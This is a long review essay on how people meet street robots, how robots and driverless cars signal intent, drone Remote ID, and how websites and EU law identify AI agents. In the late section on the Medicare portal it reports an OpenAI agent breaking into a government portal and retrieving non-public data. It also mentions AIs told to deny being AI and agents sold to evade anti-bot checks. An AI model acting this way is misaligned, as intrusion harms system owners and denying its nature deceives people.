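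The most perceptive remark came from a construction worker who had seen a robot go up and down the street all day and said "it hasn't made a single delivery". He was very likely right. Residents placed only nine orders during the trial. The other 1,400 trips were simulated and carried no cargo. Kiwibot ran them to create more encounters between robots and pedestrians, such as this one with the worker and his friends, who had stopped to stare and take photographs. After watching all day, he had good reason to doubt that the robot was making deliveries, but he could not have learned the deployer's purpose by watching.

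### Indifference, help and abuse

People more often walk past a robot than rescue or attack it, though news reports tend to feature the rescues and attacks. Pelikan and colleagues found that people rarely paid the robots any obvious attention, and the Sydney study allows a rough estimate of how few stop to help.

Yu and colleagues' estimates of foot traffic at their three sites imply that about 13,000 people passed by during the 15.5 hours. A person or group helped 29 times, or about once for every 450 passers-by. This somewhat understates people's willingness to help, because the robot was not stuck the whole time and many passers-by never noticed it. The rate was about one in 930 on the main pedestrian path and about one in 200 at the two quieter sites. Passers-by may therefore help less often on a busy street than on a quiet one, though with 29 cases and three different versions of the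 robot, this is only suggestive.

The researchers interviewed 21 people who had noticed the robot and left. Nine had not realised that it needed anything, and three were in a hurry. The other nine understood that it was in difficulty but did not intervene. Five of them felt that it was someone else's property, one saying that "it would just be rude to touch it", and three thought the problem needed someone qualified. These are sensible reasons for strangers to leave an expensive object alone when its owner is not in sight, so what looks like indifference in the footage may partly be politeness.

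Those who did help mostly enjoyed it. The robot had a pair of lenses that showed people it was unsure about the puddle, and in 27 of the 29 cases they looked through them before helping. Most then told it that the way was clear, while a few moved the leaves or gave it a push. Ten said afterwards that they trusted the robot more, and only one said less. Several liked that it still needed a human. But helping took only a few seconds and the puddle was harmless, so this is weak evidence of how people would feel if a robot repeatedly blocked their way home.

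In Pittsburgh, a woman found a Kiwibot with a wheel caught in the verge, studied it for about a minute, lifted it out and patted it on top. A construction worker held up a vacuum tube lying across the pavement so that a robot could pass under it. Another man posed his dog in front of a stuck robot for a photograph. Weinberg and colleagues also describe an earlier four-day study in Estonia, where pedestrians freed delivery robots from heavy snow. Some people on social media objected that this was free labour for the delivery companies and that the robots got stuck so often that they obstructed the pavement.

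The objection has some merit, because a company that expects the public to rescue its robots can employ fewer people to do it, and the public gets no share of the saving. But helping a stranger lift a pram over a kerb is also unpaid, and most people would not want wages for it. The difference is whether the help is an occasional kindness or something the service needs to run. None of these studies measured how many deliveries would have failed without help from passers-by.

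The best evidence of abuse comes from Pittsburgh, because the city and Kiwibot kept reports. They documented 17 incidents involving outsiders. People kicked a robot in seven of these and flipped one over or threw it into a dumpster in three. Another three were vandalism, including graffiti and a traffic cone placed on a robot. That makes 13 hostile acts in about 1,400 trips, or roughly one for every hundred. Minor incidents probably went unreported, so the real figure may be higher. The reports also include a collision with a vehicle and another with a seated café customer, although the researchers saw no collisions or near misses in 25 hours of observation.

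Even a kick can be hard to classify as abuse. The English window cleaner kicked a robot, but only after stopping work, moving aside and waiting for it. A woman in Pittsburgh used her foot to push a robot out of a grate when its screen displayed a request for help, and then photographed it. Someone who saw only the contact could have reported either of them for abuse. There is less doubt about other acts, such as when a pedestrian in England grabbed a passing robot's antenna and pulled it.

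On this evidence, most people work around the robots without comment, and few help or attack them. This does not show that the public is content. Interviews in New York over-represent people who liked the bins, because those who disliked them tended to leave or refuse to talk. The studies also recorded only what people did in front of the robot, so the video does not show anyone who disliked the robots enough to take another street.

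### Who can move aside, and who cannot

Almost everything in the recordings depends on people seeing the robot early, judging where it is going and changing course quickly. Some people can do this easily, others find it awkward and a few cannot do it at all. The worker with the trolley watched the robot throughout. The pedestrian by the lamp post could twist sideways. In Pittsburgh, a woman whose two dogs were barking at a robot stepped off the pavement into the road, and a cyclist had to swerve around her.

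None of the five studies set out to recruit disabled pedestrians, a serious omission given how much people did to let robots pass. Weinberg and colleagues did no direct research with disabled people and rarely saw anyone using mobility equipment near the robots. Kiwibot found much of one neighbourhood too difficult because pavements were cracked, missing or obstructed, and many of the trips used wider or quieter ones. Wheelchair users have the least room to get around a robot on narrow and broken pavements, so the trial avoided many of the places where a conflict was most likely.

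The team interviewed one woman in a wheelchair, who had met a Kiwibot on a pedestrian crossing. She liked its "little face" and gave it five out of five for safety, because it would stop before reaching her and wait until she had moved. There is no reason to discount her account, but waiting works only if the other person can move, as she could on a wide crossing. On a narrow pavement between a parked van and a wall, a wheelchair user who cannot easily reverse might face a robot that was also waiting, and would not have room to go around it as the airport travellers did to end their stand-off.

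Weinberg and colleagues report that during an earlier trial in Pittsburgh, a delivery robot blocked access to a dropped kerb, the ramp that wheelchair users need to get on and off the pavement. This is a single incident, and their account does not show how common such blockages are.

These studies contain no direct evidence about blind pedestrians. Brown and colleagues cite research that compared a robot with a guide dog as an aid for visually impaired people, but choosing a robot as a guide is very different from meeting one unexpectedly. It is reasonable to expect problems, since people in the videos avoided the robots mainly by watching them, and a robot that brakes without warning is hard even for a sighted person to interpret. Some pet dogs in Pittsburgh barked and lunged at the robots, and a frightened puppy had to be tugged past one. A trained guide dog might cope much better, but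 none of the studies recorded one meeting a robot.

The evidence on older people is nearly as limited. The three women at the Pittsburgh bus stop were older, and so was a couple in Aachen, Germany, who told researchers in an earlier study that a delivery robot should not be allowed on the street. These opinions do not show whether older pedestrians have more difficulty getting past the robots.

Children appear more often, usually because they stop and the adults with them cannot get them moving again. A mother with four children met a Kiwibot that halted a foot or two away. The children gathered round it, the smallest asked why it had stopped, and one reached out to touch it. She told them to walk on, but they stayed for about another minute. Stopping near a child is the safe thing for a robot to do, but it also made this one easier to inspect. On another day, two boys decided that a stationary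 robot was "dead" and pushed and pulled it for a couple of feet, then ran over to block a second one until a Kiwibot employee intervened. No child was hurt in the encounters the team watched, but the same game would be more dangerous with a heavier machine.

During the Pittsburgh trial, the local task force on disabilities was already pressing the city about electric scooters left on pavements. Companies had up to an hour to move a scooter that was blocking the way, and task force members told officials this was too long. Weinberg and colleagues apply the same objection to a stalled robot. Most pedestrians can step around one in a few seconds, but a wheelchair user with no other way past may have to wait until somebody moves it.

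## Do motion, lights and messages help people understand a machine?

Many of the awkward moments in the street and airport studies began when people could not tell whether a robot was about to stop, start or turn. Designers can try to prevent this by changing how the machine moves or by adding lights, sounds, words and gestures. Experiments suggest that both approaches can help people predict what the machine will do next. But the benefits tend to be smaller outside the laboratory, and researchers still disagree about whether driverless cars need special signals.

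### From reaching arms to hallways

In an early test of legible motion, Dragan and her colleagues showed people recordings of a robot arm reaching for an object. Viewers saw only the first part of each reach, guessed where the arm was going and rated their confidence. This test suits an arm at a table, where the person only has to watch. But people who meet a robot in a corridor are walking too, and they care more about which side it will pass them on than where it will end up.

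*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, a September 2026 study from the University of Michigan, compared these two kinds of information. The researchers built a hallway in their laboratory, 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long, where 45 people played factory inspectors. The participants walked from end to end to put stickers on a pad while a wheeled robot came the other way. Each person did this with five different programs controlling the robot.

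The baseline program steered the robot to the far end and avoided collisions, but was not designed to signal. The "destination" program also rewarded movement that made it clear which end the robot was heading for. The "fixed side" program chose left or right at random beforehand and steered that way early. The "adaptive side" program predicted which side the walker would take and chose the other. As the robot and the walker pass each other, an imaginary line between them rotates one way or the other. The last program, Social Momentum, favoured movements that strengthened whichever rotation had already begun.

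| Program | Competence (1–9) | Discomfort (1–9) | Seconds of clear passage before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 | 23% |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 | 19% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 | 18% |
| Baseline | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 | 9% |

The fourth column shows how early, in seconds, the robot and the walker settled on courses that would keep their centres at least 0.8 metres apart. With the destination program, they did so only at the last moment. In a hallway, the robot's destination is straight ahead, so the path that shows it most clearly runs up the middle, where the walker is. People already knew that the robot was going to the other end, and one complained that it "ignored my location".

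The two programs that adapted to the walker did best. People rated them 0.6 to 0.7 points more competent than the baseline, a modest but statistically significant difference. Walkers also changed speed less abruptly with each of the three programs that signalled a side than with the baseline.

It is less clear that people understood these robots better. When the researchers asked participants whether they could quickly tell where the robot was going, the answers did not differ significantly between programs. The researchers added the timing measure after the fact, and it depends on both parties, so a robot that moves aside early will score well even if the walker has understood nothing. The fixed-side program gives the best evidence that signalling itself helps. It did not take the walker's preference into account and followed the usual passing side only about half the time, yet it still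 produced a clear passage almost a second earlier than the baseline. But the robot was also leaving the middle of the hallway, which helps whether or not anyone reads it as a signal.

Another 45 people did the same task while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. They met only the baseline and the two adaptive programs. They walked more slowly than the first group (0.96 metres per second against 1.11) and reported about twice the mental demand. The researchers had expected legible motion to matter more to distracted people, but found no evidence of this. The distracted walkers' ratings no longer differed between the programs, although their movements still did. They had a clear passage 2.35 seconds ahead under Social Momentum, 1.78 under the adaptive-side program and 0.81 under the baseline.

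So a robot that picks a side early may help people who are hardly paying attention to it. But a crowded pavement would be a much harder test than this hallway, where the robot met one person at a time and moved at only 0.33 metres per second, about a fifth of a Starship robot's top speed. Most of the participants were also in their early twenties.

### Lights, words and gestures on robots

People understand a robot's words more easily than its movements, at least on video. For *Do Robots Need Body Language*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people short clips of Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. The clips showed it turning, passing someone, setting off or meeting a pedestrian at a crossing. In some, it leaned, crouched or moved a limb to signal its next action. In others, it used lights, speech or a text panel. Viewers chose from six options what they thought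 it would do next.

Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, compared two ways for a wheeled robot to send the same messages. One used only a strip of coloured LEDs, and the other used a small humanoid robot, mounted on top, that spoke, pointed and turned its head. They tested both on video with 97 people and in person with 139 visitors to the Deutsches Museum, a science museum in Munich.

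| Study | Message | Signal | People who read it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, video | The robot's next action | None | 14% |
| | | Body movement | 44% |
| | | Lights | 58% |
| | | Speech | 82% |
| | | Text | 88% |
| Schreiter and colleagues, video and museum combined | Request for attention | LEDs | 39% |
| | | Speaking figure | 85% |
| | Turning left | LEDs | 33% |
| | | Speaking figure | 77% |
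| | Error | LEDs | 77% |
| | | Speaking figure | 91% |

People who saw Spot without a signal did no better than random guessing among six options, which would be right about 17% of the time. They were still fairly confident, averaging 4.7 out of 7. When Spot signalled with body movement, they were right three times as often but slightly less confident, at 4.2. Contradictory signals, such as a lean to the left with text announcing a right turn, did not lower confidence below the level with no signal. This is a little worrying, since people should be less sure when a machine gives them two incompatible messages.

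The high score for text likely overstates how well it would work in practice. The panel displayed phrases such as "TURNING LEFT", and the researchers had enlarged it for the videos, so viewers mainly had to read it and pick the matching answer. On a street, people may be behind the robot, too far away to read the panel, or unable to read the language. Adding a second signal that agreed with the text or speech did not make predictions more accurate.

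The Munich results show how much a video test can overstate people's understanding of a signal. Averaged over all the messages, people interpreted 65% correctly online but only 35% in the museum, and accuracy fell more for the LEDs than for the speaking figure. The two groups were different people, and museum visitors watched in groups of up to 30, from various angles, and couldn't replay anything. The museum was still an easier setting than a pavement, because the team had enclosed the area to reduce distractions and a sound marked the start and end of each message.

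People understand some lights without explanation. They have learned from traffic lights and household appliances that red means trouble, and 77% recognised the red error signal. Far fewer understood that a yellow light sweeping along the strip was a turn signal, although the researchers had based it on car indicators. Drivers and pedestrians learn over years where a car's indicators are and what they mean, but they have not learned to read a strip of light around a wheeled machine in the same way.

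It can also be hard to score whether people understood a spoken message. When the robot met an obstacle, 77% of people read its red lights as an error, compared with 54% for the speaking figure and 28% for the same figure without its voice. But the voice had asked people to clear the obstacle, and the list of answers had no option for a blocked path, so someone who chose "tried to get attention" had arguably understood the message.

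### What pedestrians read from a car

Researchers have studied signals for cars much more than signals for pavement robots. In *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026) reviewed 620 publications on external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs). These are the lights, displays, sounds and projections on the outside of a vehicle that communicate its state or intention to other people. Most of the work concerns pedestrians and passenger cars.

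The "ghost driver" method was an early way to learn what people miss when a car has no driver, which is useful to know before designing a signal. A hidden person drives the car so that it looks empty, and researchers watch how pedestrians respond. This removes the sight of a driver without changing how the car moves. Tran and colleagues report that pedestrians in these trials largely relied on the same cues they take from ordinary cars, such as whether the car slowed, stopped or edged forward.

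The trials are good evidence that pedestrians can cross the road without seeing a driver. If they depended on eye contact, many would have been stuck at the kerb when the car looked empty. The trials are weaker evidence about driverless cars, because the hidden driver still brakes and creeps forward as people do, and software may not. Pedestrians may also feel less comfortable without eye contact and gestures, even if they still cross safely.

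*eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether a light would add anything. It put 40 people in virtual reality as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers in turn. The automated car had a cyan band of light on all four sides, which pulsed slowly when the car was giving way. Each person went through 18 short scenes, half of them without the light, some with bystanders in view and some with another road user crossing their path.

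| Measure | Without the light | With the light |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (−3 to 3) | 0.64 | 1.62 |
| Trust (1–5) | 2.97 | 3.72 |
| Understanding (1–5) | 3.11 | 3.93 |
| Mental demand (1–20) | 10.24 | 7.81 |
| Driver's time before entering the junction | 15.1 s | 13.8 s |
| Cyclist's time before entering the junction | 18.8 s | 20.2 s |

People clearly liked the light, but its effect on their behaviour was small and mixed. Pedestrians were not significantly quicker to step into the road. Drivers saved a little over a second at an unmarked crossroads, where German priority rules left each of three cars waiting for another. Nobody's movement could resolve that deadlock, so one would expect a signal to be most useful there. Cyclists took longer to enter the junction when the light was present. They also looked at the automated cars more in two of the three kinds of scene, which might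 explain some of the delay, although many found the simulator's brakes unrealistic.

The experiment does not show that people understand the light without being taught, because the instructions in the appendix told participants that the strip would blink as soon as the vehicle intended to let them cross. The paper nevertheless says that the researchers left the light's meaning unexplained to see whether it was intuitive. Before the other scenes, participants read that the vehicles would not communicate through a display, which may have made those scenes seem worse by comparison. Every car that signalled also gave way, so someone who trusted the light blindly would have been right every time.

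### Why virtual reality is kind to signals

Studies in virtual reality usually find clear benefits from external interfaces, while physical prototypes and hidden-driver trials give more varied results. Tran and colleagues attribute part of this difference to how effects are measured. Virtual-reality studies often record reaction times and correct answers, whereas trials in real traffic often rely on what people say afterwards. Precise measurements under identical conditions can detect a small effect that a questionnaire on a busy street would miss.

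The virtual scenes are also easier than real streets. A simulated car approaches in the same way every time, its light is clean and bright, and participants usually know that the experiment is about the car. On a real street, sun may fall on the display, a van may block the view, or a child may pull at the pedestrian's hand. Participants in a headset are also in no physical danger if they wrongly trust the light. The fall from 65% to 35% in Munich suggests how much these differences might matter, although those messages came from a robot and the online participants watched ordinary video.

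Driverless cars are now common enough that researchers could answer more of these questions by studying the cars on real streets. But the review classed only ten publications as dealing with deployment or road testing, compared with 163 on light-based designs and 153 on displays.

### Are the signals needed?

Researchers broadly agree that a vehicle should make its intention clearer with a simple visual cue, and that the cue should describe what the vehicle is doing instead of telling people what to do. Pedestrians sometimes prefer direct instructions such as "cross now". But everyone in view can see that instruction, including someone about to step in front of a different car, whereas a description such as "stopping" is true for everyone who sees it.

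Researchers disagree about whether a vehicle needs any signal beyond its own movement. Critics argue that pedestrians already rely mainly on speed and braking, so extra signals are unnecessary. Supporters answer that slowing down is ambiguous. Colley and colleagues point out that a car may slow because it is giving way, because it is driving cautiously or because its software is uncertain. The airport travellers who thought a halted robot was letting them go first had the same difficulty.

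The supporters are probably right about these moments, but a signal has to come early enough to help. Some participants in the virtual-reality study complained that the light appeared at the last second, when the car's behaviour had already made it obvious what the car would do. The paper recommends a first signal three to five seconds before the car would arrive.

A more serious worry is that people will trust the signal and stop checking the traffic. A light can malfunction, or it can be accurate about one car while another is still coming. In the pedestrian scenes of the virtual-reality experiment, the automated car in the near lane stopped and signalled, but the human-driven cars in the far lane did not stop. Someone who took the light to mean that the road was clear would have walked into their path.

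Defenders can fairly reply that brake lights and indicators sometimes fail too, and that few people would want to abolish them. But drivers have had decades to learn how far to trust an indicator. The review classed only 14 publications as dealing with malfunctions, misleading signals or over-trust, so there is little evidence on how quickly people would learn the limits of a new light.

Signals may also become less useful as more vehicles have them. One car with a pulsing light is easy to notice at a crossing, but a pedestrian facing eight must work out which ones matter while still watching the ordinary traffic. If each manufacturer chooses its own colours and patterns, the pedestrian must also learn several codes. A common standard would solve that problem, but it would not help much with the number of lights competing for the pedestrian's attention.

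Supporters add that people say they want these interfaces, that a display can explain more than a car can by stopping and going, and that it can replace some of the reassurance of eye contact. Whether an interface helps may also depend on the person. Lights don't help people who cannot see them, and Colley and colleagues cite earlier work in which visually impaired people preferred clear speech. But traffic can drown out sound, and several talking cars would be hard to follow.

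Tran and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no question with narrower ones about when a signal helps, whom it helps and what form it should take. They compare external interfaces with indicators and brake lights, which began as optional additions to hand signals. They also mention audible signals at pedestrian crossings, which major organisations of blind people in the United States once disagreed about. These examples show that early doubts can fade as designs improve, but all of these devices lasted, and examples of abandoned devices might be less encouraging. The narrower questions are more useful than the analogy because experiments can answer them.

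### What companies have put on the road

Designers have proposed animated eyes, smiling grilles and zebra crossings projected onto the road. The systems in service are much plainer. US rules restrict the colours, positions and flashing patterns of vehicle lamps, and a United Nations regulation allows only white symbols in projected light. Companies also need systems that can withstand rain and daily use.

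Waymo's main external display is a dome of LEDs on the roof. In 2020 the company used it to show identifiers that helped riders find their car. By 2023 it could also display yellow and green symbols, for instance to warn other road users that a pedestrian was crossing or a passenger was getting in or out, and it could alert cyclists that a door was about to open. Waymo has also added sounds, including alerts for emergency crews and a melody that helps riders with low vision find the car.

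Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise marker lights, which show that a car is driving itself. Red and amber were poor choices because they already have meanings in traffic. Singapore requires automated vehicles to display distinctive lighting for the same purpose. It was the only country in the review with an enacted rule specifically for such vehicles.

In China, Baidu and Pony.ai have relied mainly on the movement of their cars, and the review found no publicly documented external interface in wide use. China had drafted a standard for marker lamps by 2023 but had not formalised it when the review appeared. These findings are uncertain because the review used English-language research and describes Chinese deployments as poorly documented. If they are correct, Baidu's large fleet shows that a company can run driverless cars without special displays. The review does not compare how easy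 pedestrians find it to deal with Baidu's cars and Waymo's.

These signals differ in what they reveal about a machine's purpose.

| Signal | What an observer can learn from it | Level of purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Robot moves early to one side | Which side it will pass on | Next move |
| Robot exaggerates its reach | Which object it is going to pick up | Task, in part |
| Light band pulses | The car is giving way | Next move |
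| Turquoise marker lights | The car is driving itself | None of the three |
| Waymo's dome shows a door warning | A door is about to open | Next move |
| Waymo's dome shows a rider's identifier | The car is collecting a passenger | Task |
| Robot asks for help with an obstacle | Why it has stopped and what would let it continue | Next move |

The turquoise lights may still help pedestrians interpret the car. If they know that software is driving, they have less reason to expect a wave from the person in the front seat. But the lights look the same whether the car is about to stop or accelerate.

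None of these signals conveys the deployer's purpose, and a label naming the operator would only tell people whom to ask. Advertisements may come closest. Kiwibot bought an advertising start-up and explored turning its delivery robots into mobile billboards, which would show pedestrians at least one way the owner hoped to make money. But the screen would be showing an advertisement when pedestrians might want to know which way the robot was about to turn.

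## Can a bystander find out whose machine it is?

A pedestrian who knows whom to ask can complain, claim for damage or find out why a machine is on the street. A bystander has three separate things to learn about it: that it is a machine, whose it is, and what it is doing. The first is usually obvious on a pavement but often isn't online, where someone can exchange several messages with a software agent without realising it is one.

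The question "Whose machine is it?" can have more than one answer. A meal-delivery robot has a manufacturer, an operator and a customer waiting for the food. A software agent may involve one company that makes the AI model, another that sells the finished product, and a user who assigned the task. Someone whose gate a robot has broken needs to find the operator. Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, needed to find the user, and the name of the model would not have helped him much.

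Rules usually require one or two of the three disclosures. Turquoise marker lights show only that software is driving a car. A number plate can be traced to an owner through a register, which the police can search but passers-by generally cannot. Several US states require a delivery robot to display its operator's name and contact details, from which a pedestrian can learn where to complain but not what the robot is doing. Without such a rule, even officials may not know who operates a machine, as Glendale's councillors found.

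### What a drone broadcasts

The United States has a more elaborate system for drones, called Remote ID, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has enforced since March 2024. It covers every drone that owners must register, which is nearly all drones except recreational ones weighing 250 grams or less.

The owner registers with the FAA, giving a name, contact details and the drone's serial number. The drone then broadcasts a radio message at least once a second from take-off until it shuts down. The message contains the serial number or a temporary session number, the time, the drone's position, height and velocity, and whether it has an emergency. It also contains the position of the control station, which for a hobbyist is where the pilot is standing. An older drone can carry an add-on module instead, which reports where the drone took off.

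The messages use the same kinds of radio signal as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, so anyone within range with a suitable phone and app can read them. The app displays a number that only the FAA can connect to the registered owner. The FAA shares that information with police and security agencies but not with the public.

A resident who picks up the signal of a drone over the garden can learn the drone's height and its pilot's location, and may be able to walk over and ask what is going on. The location could be more useful than a name, but it helps less with a delivery drone, whose control station may be in an office miles away. The message doesn't describe the drone's task, so a drone filming a roof for an insurer would broadcast the same kinds of data as one filming it for a burglar.

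### The New Jersey sightings

In November 2024 people in New Jersey began reporting large drones flying at night, and similar reports soon came from neighbouring states. The FBI received more than 5,000 tips and judged about 100 worth investigating further. On 16 December the FBI, the FAA and the departments of homeland security and defence said in a joint statement that the sightings were a mixture of lawful commercial, hobby and police drones, and aeroplanes, helicopters and stars mistaken for drones.

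On 28 January 2025, the next administration's White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, read out a statement from President Trump that the FAA had authorised the drones "for research and various other reasons", and that many others belonged to hobbyists. Both accounts describe lawful flights and no foreign enemy, but the January statement puts more weight on authorised drones and leaves out the stars and aeroplanes. Neither account matched particular sightings to named operators, and the January statement did not identify the research or who was doing it.

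A Remote ID signal from the right part of the sky would have been good evidence that a light was a drone, and would have given the authorities a number to look up. A missing signal was much harder to interpret. The light might have been a star or an airliner, neither of which sends Remote ID messages, or a drone that was out of radio range, exempt, or owned by someone ignoring the rule. Airliners broadcast their identity through a separate system, so residents could identify some of the lights on a flight-tracking website, but they had to think of checking it.

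The episode also shows that a private register does little for public trust. Officials could say that the flights they knew about were lawful, and they may well have been right, but residents could not check this. After two official explanations, they still could not find out whose drone had flown over their street.

### How software agents present themselves

Websites have no equivalent of Remote ID for the agents that visit them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what the developers of 30 widely used agents had made public by the end of 2025. For 21 of the agents, it found no documented practice of telling users or other people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Companies that sell tools for building business agents generally left this disclosure to their customers.

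Websites can identify some agents from their requests. Each request from a browser or agent normally includes a user-agent string, a line of text that names the program, and comes from an internet address. The developers of seven agents published stable strings and address ranges so that websites could check both. Another six agents used strings resembling those of Google's Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses, so their requests looked like an ordinary person's. The index records neither practice for at least 17 others.

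These figures come from documents. The researchers did not test the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose themselves even though the developer hasn't written it down. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A Chrome-like string is not always a disguise, since an agent that works inside a Chrome-based browser on its user's own laptop will tend to look like Chrome because, in a sense, it is Chrome. The effect on the website is the same, though, and some developers advertise it. Browser Use, for example, markets an agent that can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

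A person who suspects that a correspondent is an AI can ask. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works, using 7,000 text exchanges and 42,000 spoken ones. AIs told only to be a helpful assistant often admitted what they were. Those told to play a person, such as a woman called Jane, admitted this much less often, and instructions never to admit to being an AI could suppress the admission almost entirely. Results also varied a good deal between companies and between text and speech.

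So a person who asks can believe "yes, I'm an AI" but can't rely on a "no", because that answer depends on instructions they can't see. Gausen and colleagues want developers to build honesty about being an AI into the models, so that the businesses deploying them could not easily remove it. Even then, an honest answer would tell Shambaugh only that an AI agent had written to him, not whose agent it was.

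### One request to a website

An agent identifier is a verifiable label that links a software agent's actions to the system and the person or firm behind it. A user-agent string on its own falls short of this, because any program can copy it. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to find out when her parcel will arrive, and the shop wants to know who is asking. With stronger methods, the exchange could go like this:

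1. The woman logs in to the shop and approves limited access for the assistant. The shop issues a delegation token, a digital permit that records her account, the agent allowed to use it, what the agent may do and when the permit expires. In this case the agent may read her orders but not change them.
2. The agent requests the order page and presents the token. It also attaches a digital signature, calculated from parts of the request with a private key that the agent's developer keeps secret.
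3. The shop looks up the developer's public key and uses it to check the signature. If the check succeeds, the request came from that developer's agent and nobody has altered the signed parts on the way.
4. The shop checks that the token is genuine and still valid, and that it covers this request. It then sends the delivery date. If the agent went on to ask for a different delivery address, the shop would refuse.

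From the signature alone, the shop would know that the request came from, say, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, but not which user had sent it. The token identifies the user. ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents in the index that signed its requests. Some agents simply work through a browser in which the user has already logged in. The shop then sees the woman's account and may have no separate sign that software is using it.

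Neither device proves what the agent is trying to do. The token limits what the agent can do, but within that limit it might be checking on a parcel or compiling a list of everything the woman has bought. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding lines to each request that declare the agent's identity, the human it represents and its intent. This would help with honest agents, since a shop could treat a delivery query differently from bulk copying of its prices. But the declared intent could be false. If the developer signs the declaration, the shop knows who made it and can hold them to it later, but still can't tell whether it is true.

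### Recognising an agent by its behaviour

A website may be able to recognise an agent that offers no identifier. For *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a test site with small tasks, such as a button that appeared only when the pointer passed over a panel and a confirmation that appeared after a delay. Six kinds of agent each went through the site 30 times, 30 people each went through it once, and three conventional crawlers also visited. The researchers recorded the timing of requests, technical details of the connections, and mouse and keyboard activity, then trained a program to tell the visitors apart.

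When it had data from complete visits, the program identified all six agents and the human visitors without error. It relied mostly on mouse and keyboard activity. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents made almost identical connections but moved the pointer and typed in different ways. But a site that wants to protect its content cannot wait for a complete visit. After three requests, the program scored a little above 60% on a measure that counts both missed agents and false identifications.

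The program got its perfect score under favorable conditions. The researchers designed the pages to bring out differences between agents, and they did not test the program on agent versions newer than those it had learned from. They warn that accuracy may fall as agents change, and they defer tests against developers who try to avoid recognition. The human participants used the research team's laptop to protect their privacy. This probably made human connections look more uniform than they would on a public website, but it would not explain the differences in how people used the mouse.

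The method can show that a visitor is probably running Browser Use, which is useful for a website to know. Despite the paper's title, it does not reveal whose agent it is, because anybody can download Browser Use. To identify the user, the website would still need a token, a login, or the cooperation of a company that keeps records.

### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia in 2026 shows how long it can take a website's owner to learn whose agent accessed it. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to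 parliament. The date of the report to the national cyber security centre comes from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
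| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity team sees the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 14 September | The team starts checking that the weakness is real |
| 15 September | The agency reports the incident to the national cyber security centre |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of it |
| 23 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it in New York |

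OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of test and training runs after its agents' July attack on the software platform Hugging Face. It took another four weeks to write to Services Australia, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Albanese said the company had taken "way too long". OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quoted the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as calling the impact "relatively minor".

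Even a signed request would have helped Services Australia only if somebody there had noticed that something was wrong, and Information Age's timeline has no entry for the agency between the break-in and the email. The signature would have pointed to OpenAI but not to the reason for the break-in, a research question about public spending, which few investigators would have guessed.

Throughout the four weeks between discovery and notice, OpenAI knew whose agent it was, whose portal it had entered and roughly what it had done. A legal deadline for telling the victim could have shortened that part of the delay, which no label could have done.

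### Does Europe's disclosure rule reach a silent machine?

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of an AI system intended to interact directly with people to design it so that those people know they are interacting with an AI. The provider is the company or body that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The requirement does not cover some law enforcement systems, or cases where it would already be obvious to a reasonably observant person that they are interacting with an AI.

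The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, a date that the Digital Omnibus amendments of that year did not change. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, the amendments delayed parts of a related duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, sound and video. Generators already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to comply, and a requirement for compatible ways of detecting watermarks starts on 2 February 2027. Mondaq's *Time Running Out As AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) gives the maximum fine for breaking the Article 50 rules as €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

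Article 50(1) requires disclosure only that a system is artificial. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) also require an AI agent to disclose on whose behalf it is acting when it deals with people while making bookings, handling correspondence or buying things. If the provider can't predict whether an agent will meet people, it must design the agent to identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely.

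This is a generous reading of an article that requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could reject this reading. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the Act contains no legal definition of an agent, so a provider might dispute whether the extra duty applies to its product.

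The Commission defines interaction as a two-way exchange of information or actions that is conversational or responsive. The exchange need not involve words, and the machine may start it. A system does not interact if it only collects data, or if it exchanges messages only with other machines and the results are not meant to reach a person. The guidelines cover robots, except industrial robots that work in closed settings.

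The matplotlib agent would easily fit this definition because it wrote to a human maintainer and answered him, but it did so in February, before the duty began. A similar agent supplied in the EU today would have to disclose that it was an AI and, on the Commission's reading, name the person behind it. This would apply even if that person ran it as a hobby, since the duty falls on the provider. Free and open-source agents are not exempt either, although the rule does not cover someone who supplies only a component rather than a working AI system.

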